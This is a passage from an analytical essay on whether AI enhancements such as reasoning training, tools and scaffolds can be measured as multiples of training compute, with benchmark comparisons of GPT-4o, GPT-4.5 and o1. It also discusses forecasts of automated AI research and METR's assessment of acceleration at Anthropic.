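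Whether a gain has a training-compute equivalent also depends on how much the baseline model is allowed to write. Gai and colleagues' theorem covers student models whose chains of thought grow with the logarithm of the input length. Current reasoning models write thousands of tokens, and a chain of polynomial length is enough for any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A search scaffold therefore has no advantage in principle over a baseline that is allowed to reason at length, though it has practical ones, such as a reliable memory and freedom from the model's limit on how much text it can read.

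### Which tool gains a model can absorb

Some tools, such as a code interpreter, can supply computation, while others, such as a camera or a news feed, supply new information. A program that searches a graph is the same length however many points the graph has, so a model that can run code on a file can solve the path problem by writing a short program. The interpreter adds no information that was not already in the file.

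*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to do without each kind of help. It used a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, and tools that read text, turn charts into tables, or locate and enlarge objects. Software reduces an image's resolution before the model receives it, but the tools can work on the original. Cui and colleagues therefore ran each tool again on the reduced image. They called the gain computation-bound if the tool still led the model to the right answer, because the evidence was already in the model's input, and information-bound if it didn't.

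Cui and colleagues then trained copies of the model by reinforcement learning, with and without tools, and tested both without tools. They measured the share of questions that only the model trained with tools could now answer. For computation-bound questions, that share peaked at about 19 percent and fell to 14 percent as training continued. For information-bound questions, it stayed at about 2 percent, which they treat as noise.

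Absorption was partial because ordinary training rewards only right answers and gives the model no reason to reproduce what a tool does. In Tool-to-Self, Cui and colleagues' method, the software gradually stops running the tools when the model asks for them. The model must then write what it expects the tool to return, and it earns a reward for coming close. This raised the absorbed share of computation-bound gains to 42 percent. The resulting model needed no tools and ran 3.6 times as fast as one that used them. It still scored lower than the best tool-using models on V*, which tests finding small details, and on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images.

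These results suggest that computation-bound gains often have a training-compute equivalent. If a network of the same size can learn part of what a tool does, a larger one can probably learn more, although nobody has measured how much pretraining that would take. Information-bound gains have no equivalent while the input stays the same. When Cui and colleagues gave the model higher-resolution images, it learned the gains that had been information-bound almost as well as the computation-bound ones. A tool can therefore have a finite CEG on one question and none on another, and changing the image resolution can move a question from one group to the other.

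Some apparent gains from tools are improvements in how well the model performs without them. Cui and colleagues cite a study of models trained to crop and enlarge images. The study attributed more than 70 percent of the improvement to better performance without the tool. Someone who tested only the finished system would attribute all of it to cropping and enlarging.

### Training runs without enough data

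No C′ exists when information is missing. When there is too little data, the fitted curve still gives a C′, but nobody could carry out the training run. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Ho and Berg warned about this problem for runs many orders of magnitude larger than the one for Grok 4, which was then one of the largest models.

With 20 training tokens per weight and six operations per weight and token, a training run uses √(20C/6) tokens, so the need for text grows with the square root of compute. A CEG of 10 implies 3.2 times as much text, and a CEG of 1,000 about 32 times as much:

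| Plain model's training compute (FLOP) | Tokens used | Tokens for a CEG of 10 | Tokens for a CEG of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 180 billion | 580 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10^26 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion | 580 trillion |

Olmo 3's first pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens. With that much text, a developer could come close to testing a CEG of 1,000 for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP. Testing the same CEG for a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would require about a hundred times as much text. Testing the hypothetical improvement worth a billion times the compute, which implied a run of 10^33 FLOP, would require about 58 quadrillion tokens.

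Developers can work around a limited supply of text, but each method changes the comparison. They can train a larger model on the same tokens, but this is no longer compute-optimal, so reaching the same score takes even more compute. They can also add synthetic text written by other models. Ho and Berg expect this to change the scaling curve substantially, in which case a curve fitted to earlier models would no longer predict C′. Synthetic text can also come from models that have already had reasoning training, as some of it did for DeepSeek-V3, and a baseline trained on such text already includes some of the enhancement that the comparison is supposed to measure.

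## Whether the gains lie on one scale

Even if more training compute could match an enhancement's gains on every test, the amount needed can differ from test to test. Saying that "reasoning training multiplies training compute by 10" means that a plain model trained with 10 times the compute would match the results on all of them.

### What a single factor requires

Let S(C) be the score of a plain model with training compute C, and Sₑ(C) the score of the same model with an enhancement. Taken literally, the claim is

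Sₑ(C) = S(k × C),

where k has to meet four conditions:

- Scale: k is the same at every amount of training compute.
- Task: k is the same on every test.
- Base model: k is the same for every family of models.
- Combination: two enhancements with factors k₁ and k₂ are together worth k₁ × k₂.

The number of points gained may still differ between tests, because a tenfold increase in compute adds more points on some tests than on others.

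The combination condition follows from the others if "every family" includes models that already have another enhancement. Adding the second enhancement to a model with the first then gives S₁(k₂ × C), which equals S(k₁ × k₂ × C). If the combined gain is not the product of the two factors, at least one enhancement has a different factor for models that already have the other.

### Differences in scale and base model

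The transformer's advantage grew with scale, and some scaffolds helped one model and hurt another, so the scale and base-model conditions do not hold in general. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) studied how regular such differences are. It collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that account for the most variation between models.

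The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation. A second, which emphasised mathematics and code, and a third, mostly programming, brought the total to about 97 percent. Within each model family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differed in how much compute they needed to reach a given level.

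This allowed Ruan and colleagues to place every model on an axis measured in the training compute of one reference family, Llama 2:

log(equivalent compute) = (β · S + α − b) / w.

Here S is the model's position on the three components, β and α are the weights that best predict the task, and w and b describe how Llama 2 models improve on that task with compute. The result is the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match the other model. The method measures every task in the same unit, but it doesn't put models on a single scale, because it fits the weights separately for each task. A model can be equivalent to a large Llama 2 in programming and a small one in common sense.

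Ruan and colleagues predicted gains on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting, with and without a majority vote over five answers. Curves fitted to 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2 accurately predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. Neither gain was equivalent to a constant multiple of training compute. The gain from chain of thought grew much faster with scale than the gain from voting. It also depended more on a model's general knowledge and programming ability, so two models with the same score without these techniques could benefit by different amounts.

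A factor that changes with scale does little harm in a rough comparison if researchers state the scale and don't apply the factor far beyond it. Differences between base models matter more for scaffolds, because an average factor can hide that a scaffold makes some models worse.

A technique may also be unavailable at the largest scale for practical reasons. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI could not yet apply its reasoning methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, because the necessary experiments would have taken too much time and compute. If so, a factor of 10 measured on a smaller model would not have helped OpenAI improve the larger one.

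### Whether two factors multiply

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores for reasoning training and majority voting, separately and together. The table compares single answers with the most common of 64. The gains are in log-odds, which convert directly into multiples of compute when scores follow an S-curve.

| Model | AIME, single answer (%) | AIME, majority (%) | Gain in log-odds | GPQA, single answer (%) | GPQA, majority (%) | Gain in log-odds |
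|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 | 0.41 | 50.6 | 56.1 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 56.7 | 0.49 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 0.27 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 | 0.54 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 0.04 |

On AIME, a mathematics competition, voting was worth about as much to the reasoning models as to GPT-4o, so the two factors roughly multiply. On the GPQA science questions, they multiply for o1-preview but not for o1. If voting had helped o1 as much as it helped GPT-4o, o1 would have scored about 81 percent with voting instead of 78. This may be because voting corrects occasional mistakes, while o1 mostly repeated its remaining science mistakes on every attempt. The difference is only about six questions, so it could also be due to chance.

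In Fang and colleagues' experiment, the combined gain from retrieval and voting was also close to the product of the two separate gains. An error of this size hardly matters for two techniques, but it compounds when many are combined. In SaferAI's calculation, allowing for overlap reduced a product of 860 million to 45,000.

### GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1

The task condition can be checked with three OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had much more pretraining than GPT-4o but no reasoning training, while o1 is a reasoning model that probably started from GPT-4o or a similar model. If extra pretraining and reasoning training are both equivalent to multiplying training compute, they should improve the same abilities in the same proportions.

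The scores come from o1's announcement and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025). SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and MMMU asks questions about images.

| Test | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4.5 (%) | o1 (%) | o1's gain in log-odds divided by GPT-4.5's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 50.6 or 53.6 | 71.4 | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 74.4 | 1.9 |
| MMMU (images) | 69.1 | 74.4 | 78.2 | 1.8 |
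| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 47 | 0.4 |

OpenAI published a different GPQA score for GPT-4o in each announcement, and the ratio compares each new model with the score published alongside it.

The last column tests the single-scale claim without estimating compute. On an S-curve, the gain in log-odds is the test's slope multiplied by the logarithm of k. Dividing o1's gain by GPT-4.5's cancels the slope, so the ratio should be the same on every test if the claim holds.

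The ratio is similar for science, mathematics and images. The ratio from GPQA predicts that o1 would score 60 percent on AIME. It scored 74, but AIME 2024 had only 30 questions, so chance could explain the difference. The same ratio predicts 74 percent on SimpleQA, where o1 scored 47. Chance cannot explain that difference, because SimpleQA has more than 4,000 questions.

A likely reason is that a model can recall only facts it learned in training, and it learns more of them in a larger pretraining run. Reasoning may help a model find or check facts it has learned, but it cannot supply a missing name or date. The scores of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, fit this explanation. It beat GPT-4.5 on GPQA, with 79.7 percent, and on AIME, with 87.3 percent, but scored only 15 percent on SimpleQA, less than half of GPT-4o's score.

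Two tests of the same subject can also rank models differently. On SWE-bench Verified, o3-mini solved 61 percent of the programming problems and GPT-4.5 solved 38 percent. On SWE-Lancer Diamond, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, o3-mini scored 10.8 percent, GPT-4.5 scored 32.6 percent, and GPT-4o scored 23.3 percent.

The only evidence on writing is human preferences. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* reports that testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 56.8 to 63.2 percent of comparisons, depending on the type of request. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that OpenAI had people compare GPT-4o with o1-preview, an early version of o1. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some language tasks, and they preferred GPT-4o for personal writing. The two comparisons used different prompts, so their percentages cannot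 be compared. Still, extra pretraining was associated with better writing, while reasoning training did not improve every kind of writing and may have made personal writing worse.

Turning these results into compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) requires the ratio of GPT-4.5's training compute to GPT-4o's, which OpenAI has not disclosed. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 6.4 × 10^25 for GPT-4.5, a ratio of 1.7. However, it inferred both figures from benchmark scores, so using them here would be circular, because the inference assumes the relation between scores and compute that the comparison is supposed to test. Epoch AI did not apply this method to o1, because reasoning models may follow a different relation.

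Hardware gives an independent estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 3.5 × 10^14 operations per second, about a third of its maximum, the run used between 1.1 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The same analysis puts GPT-4o at 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 may have used 2 to 50 times as much compute, with a midpoint of about 10. Reasoning training for o1 probably added between 1 and 30 percent to the compute of its base model.

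| Assumed ratio of GPT-4.5's compute to GPT-4o's | CEG of o1 in science | CEG in mathematics | CEG in factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 36 | 85 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 440 | 1,900 | 4.2 |

These values are based on the assumption that all of GPT-4.5's improvement came from compute. OpenAI also mentions better architecture, optimisation and post-training. If those helped, the true CEGs are higher. Ho and Berg's estimate of about 9 for o1 on GPQA corresponds to a compute ratio of about 4, well inside the range.

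With a ratio of 10, a single factor of about 50 would roughly describe o1's gains in science and mathematics. It would be wrong by a factor of more than 20 for factual recall, and possibly wrong in direction for personal writing. Of the four conditions, the task condition therefore causes the largest errors when it fails. Ho and Berg's own results, which ranged from 1 to 100 across tests and models, also support this conclusion.

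### How many dimensions benchmark scores have

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts all three models on one scale. It is a regularly updated version of the formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI gives GPT-4o a score of 128.8, GPT-4.5 137.6 and o1 142.7. The 90 percent intervals for GPT-4.5 and o1 do not overlap, so their order on the index is fairly secure. o1's gain over GPT-4o is 1.6 times GPT-4.5's, the same ratio as on the science questions. Someone who knew only the index would expect o1 to beat GPT-4.5 at factual recall as well.

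A single number nevertheless predicts most scores well. Ho and colleagues found that the formula explained an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results. It also explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The median share explained for individual benchmarks was 62 percent.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for further dimensions in the same data. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all its main benchmarks. When the other components were compared with components from random data of the same shape, only the second came close to being distinguishable from noise. It had positive weights on tests in which an agent operates a computer, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest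 on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

Several choices in this analysis favour finding a single dimension. It kept only the best score for models with several reasoning settings, which removes the difference between short and long reasoning. It filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases, which can make models look more alike than they are. None of the tests with large weights in the first component mainly measures factual recall or writing, where GPT-4.5 and o1 differ from the general pattern.

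Other analyses find different numbers of dimensions. Ruan and colleagues cite Ilić, who found that a single factor explained 85 percent of performance on two leaderboards, and Burnell and colleagues, who needed three factors to explain 82 percent on another. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes this conflict to differences in the models and tests each study included.

Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95 percent of the variance among the post-trained models, but only the first rose clearly with pretraining compute. This suggests that differences in the other two come from something else, such as data or post-training. Ruan and colleagues, however, found that the lesser components generally rose with compute within a model family. The two results are compatible if differences between families hide the trend when researchers pool the families.

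On four of Zhang and colleagues' six benchmarks, the highest score attainable with a given amount of compute barely changed as post-training changed, so newer post-training had a compute multiple close to 1. In mathematics, attainable scores rose mainly for models with the most pretraining compute. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a model with 13 billion weights rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which relies more on knowledge. Better pretraining data contributed to both increases, so they do not measure post-training alone. But no single multiple of compute explains why attainable scores rose in mathematics and barely changed on four other benchmarks.

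The newest models are still stronger in some subjects than in others. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress.

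### Why correlation between released models cannot settle the question

Suppose factual recall depends only on pretraining and mathematics only on reasoning training. Each tenfold increase in the relevant compute adds 20 percentage points. A developer releases three models, each with ten times as much of both kinds of training as the last, and they score 20, 40 and 60 percent on both tests. The scores correlate perfectly and a component analysis finds one dimension, even though the two abilities are independent. A fourth model with the largest pretraining run and the least reasoning training would score 60 percent in recall and 20 percent in mathematics, and one dimension would no longer account for all the scores.

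Real developers behave much like this one, in that they tend to increase pretraining, improve data and add post-training with each generation. In an article on correlations between benchmarks, Epoch AI notes that models released years apart perform differently on almost any task, which raises the correlations when the data cover a long period.

Epoch AI's analysis of the Claude component describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on many tasks, and a "contingent" world, where developers improve many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics. It suggests testing models on something unusual that no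 developer had trained for, but outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

The term "general intelligence" also originally referred only to correlation. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the psychological term describes how abilities vary together, not how many abilities someone has. A model's gains in many skills therefore don't show that those skills share a cause.

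Separating the causes requires models that differ in one input at a time. GPT-4.5 and o1 come close, so they are more informative on this question than hundreds of models that improved in every way at once. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments are better controlled because they varied pretraining and reinforcement learning independently. They showed that reinforcement learning helped more when the model had more pretraining.

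### The arguments for one scale and for several

Supporters of a single scale can point to how broad the gains are. OpenAI found that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, from law to physics. This is good evidence that reasoning training helps with more than mathematics. But all 57 subjects use the same multiple-choice format, and the average score rose only from 88.0 to 90.8 percent. MMLU also does not test whether a model can recall an obscure fact without seeing answer options.

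Measuring gains in compute has the further advantage of relying only on how a test ranks models. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that measures of capability usually rank models correctly, but that nobody knows whether equal steps on them represent equal improvements. If someone changed every score on a test without changing the ranking, the same unenhanced model would still match the enhanced one, so the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) would stay the same. This makes compute a good unit for gains on each test, but gives no reason to expect the same gain on all of them.

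Uneven profiles are the main evidence for several scales, but they are not unique to post-training. Model families with similar training compute also differ, depending for example on how much code was in their pretraining data. Pretraining compute is therefore a single scale only for a fixed mixture of data. This does not justify a single factor for post-training, because researchers would have to specify the plain model's data mixture before they could calculate k.

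Interactions are less of a problem if they are regular. Ruan and colleagues predicted the gain from chain of thought at larger scales even though the gain was not constant, so a curve for k could replace the single value. However, a curve for each pair of enhancements would require far more measurements, and few exist.

Cost raises a different kind of objection, because two equally capable systems can differ in price. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 illustrates this saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train without reasoning methods. With them, $20 million of pretraining and the same spending on post-training would give the same performance. Epoch AI calls the factor of 10 a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. The example also leaves out the cost of longer answers. A scale of capability can omit that cost, but readers who take "ten times the compute"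 as a statement about money need to know about it.

A shared scale fits the evidence at least roughly for problems that a model can work out step by step, but not when factual recall and writing are included. OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as "two axes of intelligence", though it did so when announcing a model that lagged behind the company's reasoning models in mathematics.

### A vector instead of a single number

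The alternative to a single scale is to describe a system by several quantities, such as its training compute, its inference compute per task and the tools it can use. A result then depends on all three, and evaluators can report it without converting everything into training compute. GPT-4.5 has more training compute than o1 but uses less inference compute per answer, so neither is ahead on every quantity. This description matches their scores better than a ranking that puts o1 first.

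Training compute would have to be split into pretraining and reinforcement learning. Otherwise o1 would have almost the same description as a copy of GPT-4o that writes equally long answers without having learned to use them. With the split, a simple model for small changes on a given test is

gain in log-odds = a × log(pretraining ratio) + b × log(reinforcement learning ratio) + c × log(inference ratio),

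where each ratio compares the new amount with the old, and a, b and c depend on the test. A single scale is the special case in which a, b and c keep the same proportions on every test. The results for GPT-4.5 and o1 suggest that a is relatively large for factual recall, and that b and c are relatively large for mathematics. The formula leaves out interactions, so Shen and colleagues' finding would require b to grow with pretraining.

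Tool access does not fit into such a formula because it is a list of tools, and a web browser is neither more nor less tool access than a code interpreter. A system with both should do at least as well as a system with only one if it can ignore a tool it does not need, but the experiments with scaffolds show that models do not always do so.

A vector is also harder to fill in. Developers seldom publish how much reinforcement learning they used, and Epoch AI's range for o1 and related models spans a factor of 30. The vector omits the quality of the training data, so two systems with identical vectors could still perform differently.

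A vector does not remove the need for conversion either. A developer needs an exchange rate between more pretraining and longer answers to decide which would improve a product at lower cost. A CEG can provide that rate for one kind of task, at a stated scale and with a stated base model.

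## How forecasts and safety rules use the number

Forecasts cover models that nobody has trained yet, and legal thresholds apply to every model above a certain amount of compute. Forecasters and regulators therefore tend to treat the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) as a general multiplier rather than one specific to a task, scale and base model. Forecasters also need to know how fast it grows.

### Post-training gains in forecasts of automated research

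Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the research that improves AI. Better systems would then do more and better research, which would produce even better systems. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could keep accelerating progress even with a fixed stock of chips.

Their definition of software covers nearly everything except hardware, so fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolds count alongside training algorithms and data. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* also counts ways of using inference compute, such as o1's long reasoning. In a forecast of this kind, post-training adds one more factor to effective compute:

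effective compute = pretraining efficiency × post-training gain × training compute.

If pretraining efficiency and the post-training gain each triple every year, effective compute grows ninefold a year before anyone buys more chips.

Eth and Davidson distinguish efficiency improvements, which let a system do the same thing with less compute, from capability improvements, which let it do something new or do the same thing better. Efficiency is easier to measure. For example, OpenAI found that the best image recognition algorithms of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much compute to run as their 2012 predecessors to get the same results. But Eth and Davidson see no obvious way to measure the progress from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which was better at conversation and had a convenient interface. A CEG expresses a capability improvement as if it were an efficiency improvement. All the difficulties of finding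 C′, the compute a plain model would need, therefore also affect any forecast that uses a CEG.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on the return on research effort, r. If researchers double the total effort they have ever put in, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. In terms of yearly growth,

r = doublings of efficiency per year / doublings of cumulative research effort per year.

When r is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency, so the same chips can support more than twice as much automated research and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, each round of this feedback loop adds less than the one before.

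The estimated rate of software progress can determine whether r is above or below 1. Suppose cumulative research effort quadruples every year, which is two doublings. If software efficiency triples each year, or 1.58 doublings, r is 1.58/2, or 0.79. If efficiency grows tenfold, or 3.32 doublings, r is 1.66.

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho says that existing estimates of r assumed a threefold rate of software improvement, and he now thinks tenfold is closer. He expects the change to raise r several-fold, though the formula alone gives a factor of only 2.1. The formula also requires the rate of software improvement and the growth of research effort to come from the same period. Ho is unsure how fast software improved before the recent rise of post-training. Dividing a rate from the reasoning-model years by the growth of research effort over a much longer period would give a misleading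 r.

Ho has another objection, which points the other way. In the usual models, software progress depends on research effort, and sometimes also on compute for experiments, but not on the growth of training runs. But some techniques become useful only at large scale. Ho thinks reasoning training and learning from human ratings would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Part of the measured progress in post-training may therefore come from larger base models, and that part would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing. He now thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he used to, but still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at 15 percent.

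Eth and Davidson accept that long training runs and limited compute for experiments would slow the loop. They reply that more efficient algorithms also shorten training runs and reduce the compute that experiments need. Better training data may offer another way around the limit. Ho thinks that improved tasks for reinforcement learning might raise performance without larger runs, though nobody has measured by how much.

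### Yearly rates

Ho's essay collects published estimates of how fast software reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, including those by Scher and by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. The table also includes SaferAI's forecast for post-training enhancements.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
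| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Anthropic | Post-training | 3× | none given |
| Lifland and colleagues | Post-training | 10× | 4× to 40× |
| Ho's own guess | All software | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Anthropic's figure comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. The company called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning. Ho knows of no other main estimate for post-training, and he warns that developers publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend. Multiplying Anthropic's 3 by the 3 for pretraining gives 9, close to Ho's 10, but the agreement means little because Anthropic's figure is unexplained and Ho's is a judgment with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50.

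Compounding a yearly rate over several years is one way to test it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress every year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient. Ho finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone improved that much, and suspects that better data and the growth of training runs explain much of the gain.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, applies the same test to a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Over seven years, that rate would compound to a factor of 16,000. The essay compares this with the fall in training costs from GPT-2 to nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5× a year. The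 essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, which leaves 100 for everything else, or about 1.9× a year. However, nanochat tests progress only at GPT-2's level, where reasoning training would have contributed little. The essay includes reasoning training and tools among changes it describes as "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'".

### A tenfold gain and a tenfold yearly rate

Ho and Berg estimate that models with reasoning training were ahead of models without it by a factor of about 10. This gap becomes a yearly rate only if someone specifies how long the improvement took and identifies another of the same size for the next period. A single tenfold gain is 10× a year if spread over one year, 3.2× a year over two years, and 1.6× a year over five.

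Many techniques can deliver their gain only once. A developer who has taught a model to write chains of thought cannot get the same improvement by teaching it again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this point about engineering work on chips, where a program cannot use more than 100 percent of a processor and a weight cannot take up less than one bit. Such work may yield a large multiple at first, but these limits cap how far it can grow.

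Gains on different tasks do not compound either. Suppose developers find one technique a year for three years, each equivalent to a 3× increase in training compute. If all three improve mathematics and their gains do not overlap, the total gain in mathematics is 27×. If one improves mathematics, another web research and the third instruction following, each skill gains 3× over the three years, or 1.4× a year. A forecaster who multiplied the published figures would get 27× in both cases.

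A single discovery can still look like a steady rate of improvement for a while, because developers take time to exploit it. By Ord's estimate, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning has a CEG of about 2.2. A developer who starts with reinforcement learning at 1 percent of pretraining compute can make two such increases before the two stages are equal. If that takes two years, post-training appears to improve by 2.2× a year. The next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5, so the trend would be much harder to continue after those two years.

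### Thirty times the tokens and a thirtieth of the copies

Forecasts of automated research care about how many AI researchers a company can run as well as how good each one is. Effective compute combines these badly when an enhancement works through longer answers. The following illustration uses invented numbers for a company whose chips can run 300,000 copies of a base model at once. Each row below the first describes an improvement with a CEG of 10, and all three reach the same score:

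| Model | Compute per task | Copies at once |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1× | 300,000 |
| Same size, trained on better data | 1× | 300,000 |
| Trained with ten times the compute | 3.2× | about 95,000 |
| Same size, with reasoning that takes 30 times the tokens | 30× | 10,000 |

The larger model takes 3.2 times the compute per task because, in compute-optimal training, the number of weights grows with the square root of training compute. The table leaves out the extra compute that attention uses in long answers. Including it would make the last row worse.

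A forecast that recorded only the CEG would treat the three improvements as equal, although one leaves the company with 30 times as many researchers as another. The reasoning model could still be the best choice. If the base model cannot solve a research problem, 300,000 copies of it may achieve less than 10,000 copies of a better one. The company can also save long reasoning for hard problems. If a tenth of tasks need it, the average task takes 3.9 times the usual compute, and the chips can run about 77,000 copies.

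Falling prices offset less of the factor of 30 than they seem to. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance falls by a median of 73× a year, which would cancel that factor in under ten months. But part of that decline comes from new chips, which a fixed stock excludes. Improvements that let the same chips produce more tokens also raise the number of copies in every row, so the chips can still run only a thirtieth as many copies of the reasoning model as of the base model.

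### How METR measured acceleration at Anthropic

A company that records its own training runs could in principle replace these guesses with measurements. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to such records in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list includes data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, the training compute for each, and the scores of unreleased models.

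The main published measurement uses benchmark performance, not compute equivalents. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

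METR also had estimates of algorithmic progress, which are closer to a CEG, but Anthropic redacted them. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence it had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the compute-based figures support the twofold estimate or how much of the progress came from post-training.

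"Twice as fast" on such an index does not mean twice the compute multiplier. If the index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its speed squares the yearly factor, so growth of 10× a year becomes 100×. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, converts METR's result into compute in this way. Let c be the yearly growth that comes from training compute and m the growth from better methods, both in logarithms. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so better methods must supply the whole increase:

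new m = 2(c + m) − c = 2m + c.

If training compute used to provide between a third and half of the growth, which is Cotra's range, methods now have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Methods that once tripled efficiency every year would now have to multiply it by 16 to 27 every year.

Cotra then estimates how much researchers' labour must have increased to produce this speed-up. Discovering better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the increase in labour must be the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, she puts the required increase at 4 to 9 times, and at perhaps 10 once the easier discoveries have run out. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about 12 times. The agreement is suggestive, but the calculation squares a rough number that depends on treating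 index points as a measure of compute.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Using a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, he finds that counting the extra research compute brings AI's share below half. This does not conflict with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments and final training runs are different uses of chips.

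The distinction between a level and a rate matters here too. In a comment on the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's acceleration might be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, some of what looks like AI speeding up research comes from exploiting one post-training discovery, and the speedup may not happen again. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, but its public evidence cannot separate the two explanations for the months since then.

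### Safety margins in company policies

A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities learns what the model can do with the enhancements available at the time. People may find better ones before the next test, so the developer needs a safety margin to allow for them.

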